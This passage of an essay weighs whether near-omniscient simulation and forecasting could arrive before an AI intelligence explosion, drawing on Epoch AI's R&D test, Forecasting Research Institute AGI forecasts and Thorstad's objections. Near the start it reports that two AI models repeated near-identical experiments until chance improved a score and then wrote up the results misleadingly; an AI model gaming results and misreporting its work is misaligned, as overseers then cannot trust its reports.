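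Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly.

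Newer models that seemed to remember the human method still failed to match it, so the models struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, likewise criticizes most evaluations for covering narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast. Their test covers one method, and the two models that hadn't seen it are no longer the newest. The test shows that those models lacked an important ability, but it gives little indication of how long AI will lack it.

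### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

A much larger group of forecasters gives later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance that it would happen by the end of 2065.

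These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Combining the experts' two answers gives a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s.

This milestone could also come before an explosion, since a system could meet the definition without improving itself very quickly. But an explosion might start before the panel recognised AGI, because AI could take over its own improvement while it was still worse than people at law or accounting.

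The panel has probably underestimated the pace. It expected the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The panelists answered half a year before METR reported on Anthropic, so many would presumably give earlier dates now.

If we take their dates at face value, the 125-metre grid would come a decade or more before AGI. The metre-scale grid would arrive at about the same time as AGI only if computing power grew at a rate that physics rules out. At any realistic rate, it would arrive decades later. Chalmers's cautious estimate allows decades between human-level AI and the explosion, so simulators would have until perhaps 2070. If computing power grew tenfold per decade, they would have the 125-metre grid by then, but little more.

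### Thorstad's case against an explosion

An intelligence explosion may not follow from any of these milestones. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but denies that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have given. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can stall the whole process, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

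The disagreement about ideas comes down to two numbers. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability makes AI research 2^a times faster, but the next doubling takes 2^b times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes

2^(b − a)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and b − a is −0.5, ten doublings take 3.3 years and even an endless series of them would finish within 3.5. If b − a is +0.5, ten doublings take 75 years. AI does the research in both cases, but only the first is an explosion.

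Thorstad's best-known example of declining research productivity is Moore's law. Keeping chips improving at the same pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so the effort required rose by only about 14% per doubling. AI that became 14% more productive as a researcher every time its capability doubled would keep up. Thorstad can reply that doubling transistors is nothing like doubling intelligence, which nobody has a good way to measure. So his example shows that b is above zero, but not that it is above a.

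The bottlenecks he describes would limit how far an intelligence explosion could go. If nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold. Building chip factories and power stations is likely to be in the slow tenth. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, far more progress than simulation could make in that year.

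METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and this kind of evidence was missing in 2022. Thorstad objected that Chalmers had argued from a single moment in the history of computing. The same objection applies to METR's finding, because a single year of acceleration can't show that the acceleration will last.

Thorstad's last argument against an intelligence explosion applies at least as strongly to near-omniscient prediction. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. Anyone who uses this finding to argue against an explosion has to accept slow returns from bigger simulations too. AI research might have a way around slow returns, since a better AI can look for better methods, whereas running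 a simulation on a finer grid doesn't make the next refinement any easier.

### Why the two developments are linked

The timing claim requires computing power to grow quickly while AI improves slowly. That combination is unlikely because companies are building most of the new chips for AI. If AI disappoints investors, spending on chips will fall. Computing power for science would then probably grow at about its old pace, delaying the 125-metre grid from the 2030s to the late 2050s or 2060s.

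If AI succeeds, investors keep paying for chips, but the intelligence explosion is also likely to come sooner. Scientists may then get excellent hardware but have little time to use it before the explosion makes the programs people write unimportant.

Progress in forecasting human affairs depends even more directly on AI, because the best event forecasters run on general language models. Developers could try to remove those models' other abilities, such as programming, but no team has built a leading event forecaster that lacks those abilities.

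An intelligence explosion, by contrast, may not require more chips. Anthropic's computing power has grown, but METR found that this growth did not explain the recent speed-up. If better training methods make each chip do more, developers can improve AI quickly with the hardware they already have. A new training method does not help a climate model limited by memory bandwidth, though it may help a learned emulator.

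Software progress still takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. This suggests that the typical researcher would rather lose the agents than half the team's compute. A shortage of compute could therefore slow an intelligence explosion driven by software progress, and it would slow simulations directly.

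### Ways the order could reverse

A long halt to AI research would give simulation its best chance of coming first. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A halt that began today would have to last into the mid-2030s for the 125-metre grid to come first. For the metre-scale grid, it would have to last until about 2050, and chipmakers would have to sustain the boom throughout.

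If AI development were halted, chipmakers would still need customers. Companies might keep buying chips to run existing AI models, and those chips could also run simulations. But investors are paying for the chip boom because they expect better models, and no weather service has a comparable budget. A halt would also make an AI-driven economic boom less likely, and Epoch AI thinks the fastest growth in compute depends on such a boom. Governments would probably restrict chips to enforce the halt, since counting chips is much easier than finding out what researchers are working on. They could possibly halt AI development without ending the chip boom, but that would be an odd policy.

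The order would also reverse if an intelligence explosion never came. Near-omniscient prediction could then arrive as late as 2300 and still be first. The extra centuries would help with predictions that only need more computing power, but not with forecasting the weather on a particular day next year, which the middle reading requires, because chaos limits that forecast however long people work on it. Some of Thorstad's reasons for expecting no explosion, such as limits on energy and harder research, would also slow progress in simulation.

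The weak reading has a better chance of coming first, if meeting it in a few fields is enough. Forecasters of planetary orbits and sealed boxes of gas met it long ago, and weather forecasters could follow. Google's newest weather model gained about six hours of lead time over one little more than a year older. Twenty such gains would add the five days that the atmosphere seems to allow, and at that pace they would take until the late 2040s. A single pair of models is weak evidence that the pace will hold. If it does, weather forecasting might reach its limit before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, though well after the AI Futures Project's dates.

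Few people would call software near-omniscient if it predicted only weather and orbits as well as possible. Meeting the weak reading in almost every subject would take something close to AGI.

### Could better prediction speed up AI research?

Some kinds of narrow prediction would bring an intelligence explosion closer. AI researchers use much of their computing power to test which ideas work. A program that could predict the results of experiments would let them skip most of the failures. People in the field call the human version of this skill "research taste", and Lifland and colleagues extrapolate its growth in AI models to estimate when AI will become a superhuman researcher.

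Such a program could have helped the models in Owen and Bye's test, which each spent thousands of dollars of GPU time without finding a method close to the human one. With a good predictor, they could have compared thousands of candidates first and run only the most promising. The predictor wouldn't need to predict the random variation between training runs, since an accurate average is enough to choose a method. No one knows whether such a shortcut exists for truly new methods, and some results may be impossible to learn without running the experiment.

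Other forecasts would do less to speed up AI research. Better models of how atoms move could help engineers find materials for faster chips, but a new factory to make them takes years to build. An extra day of warning before a cyclone would save lives but would not help AI research.

A predictor that met the middle reading would cover all these subjects at once. It could forecast any large-scale quantity, including a proposed AI system's score on a test. Its owner could describe a million designs, ask how each would perform, build the best, and then repeat this with that system's help. An intelligence explosion would probably follow soon, if the growth that Thorstad doubts is possible. Near-omniscient prediction could still come first, but only by a short time, unless everyone with access agreed never to use it to design better AI.
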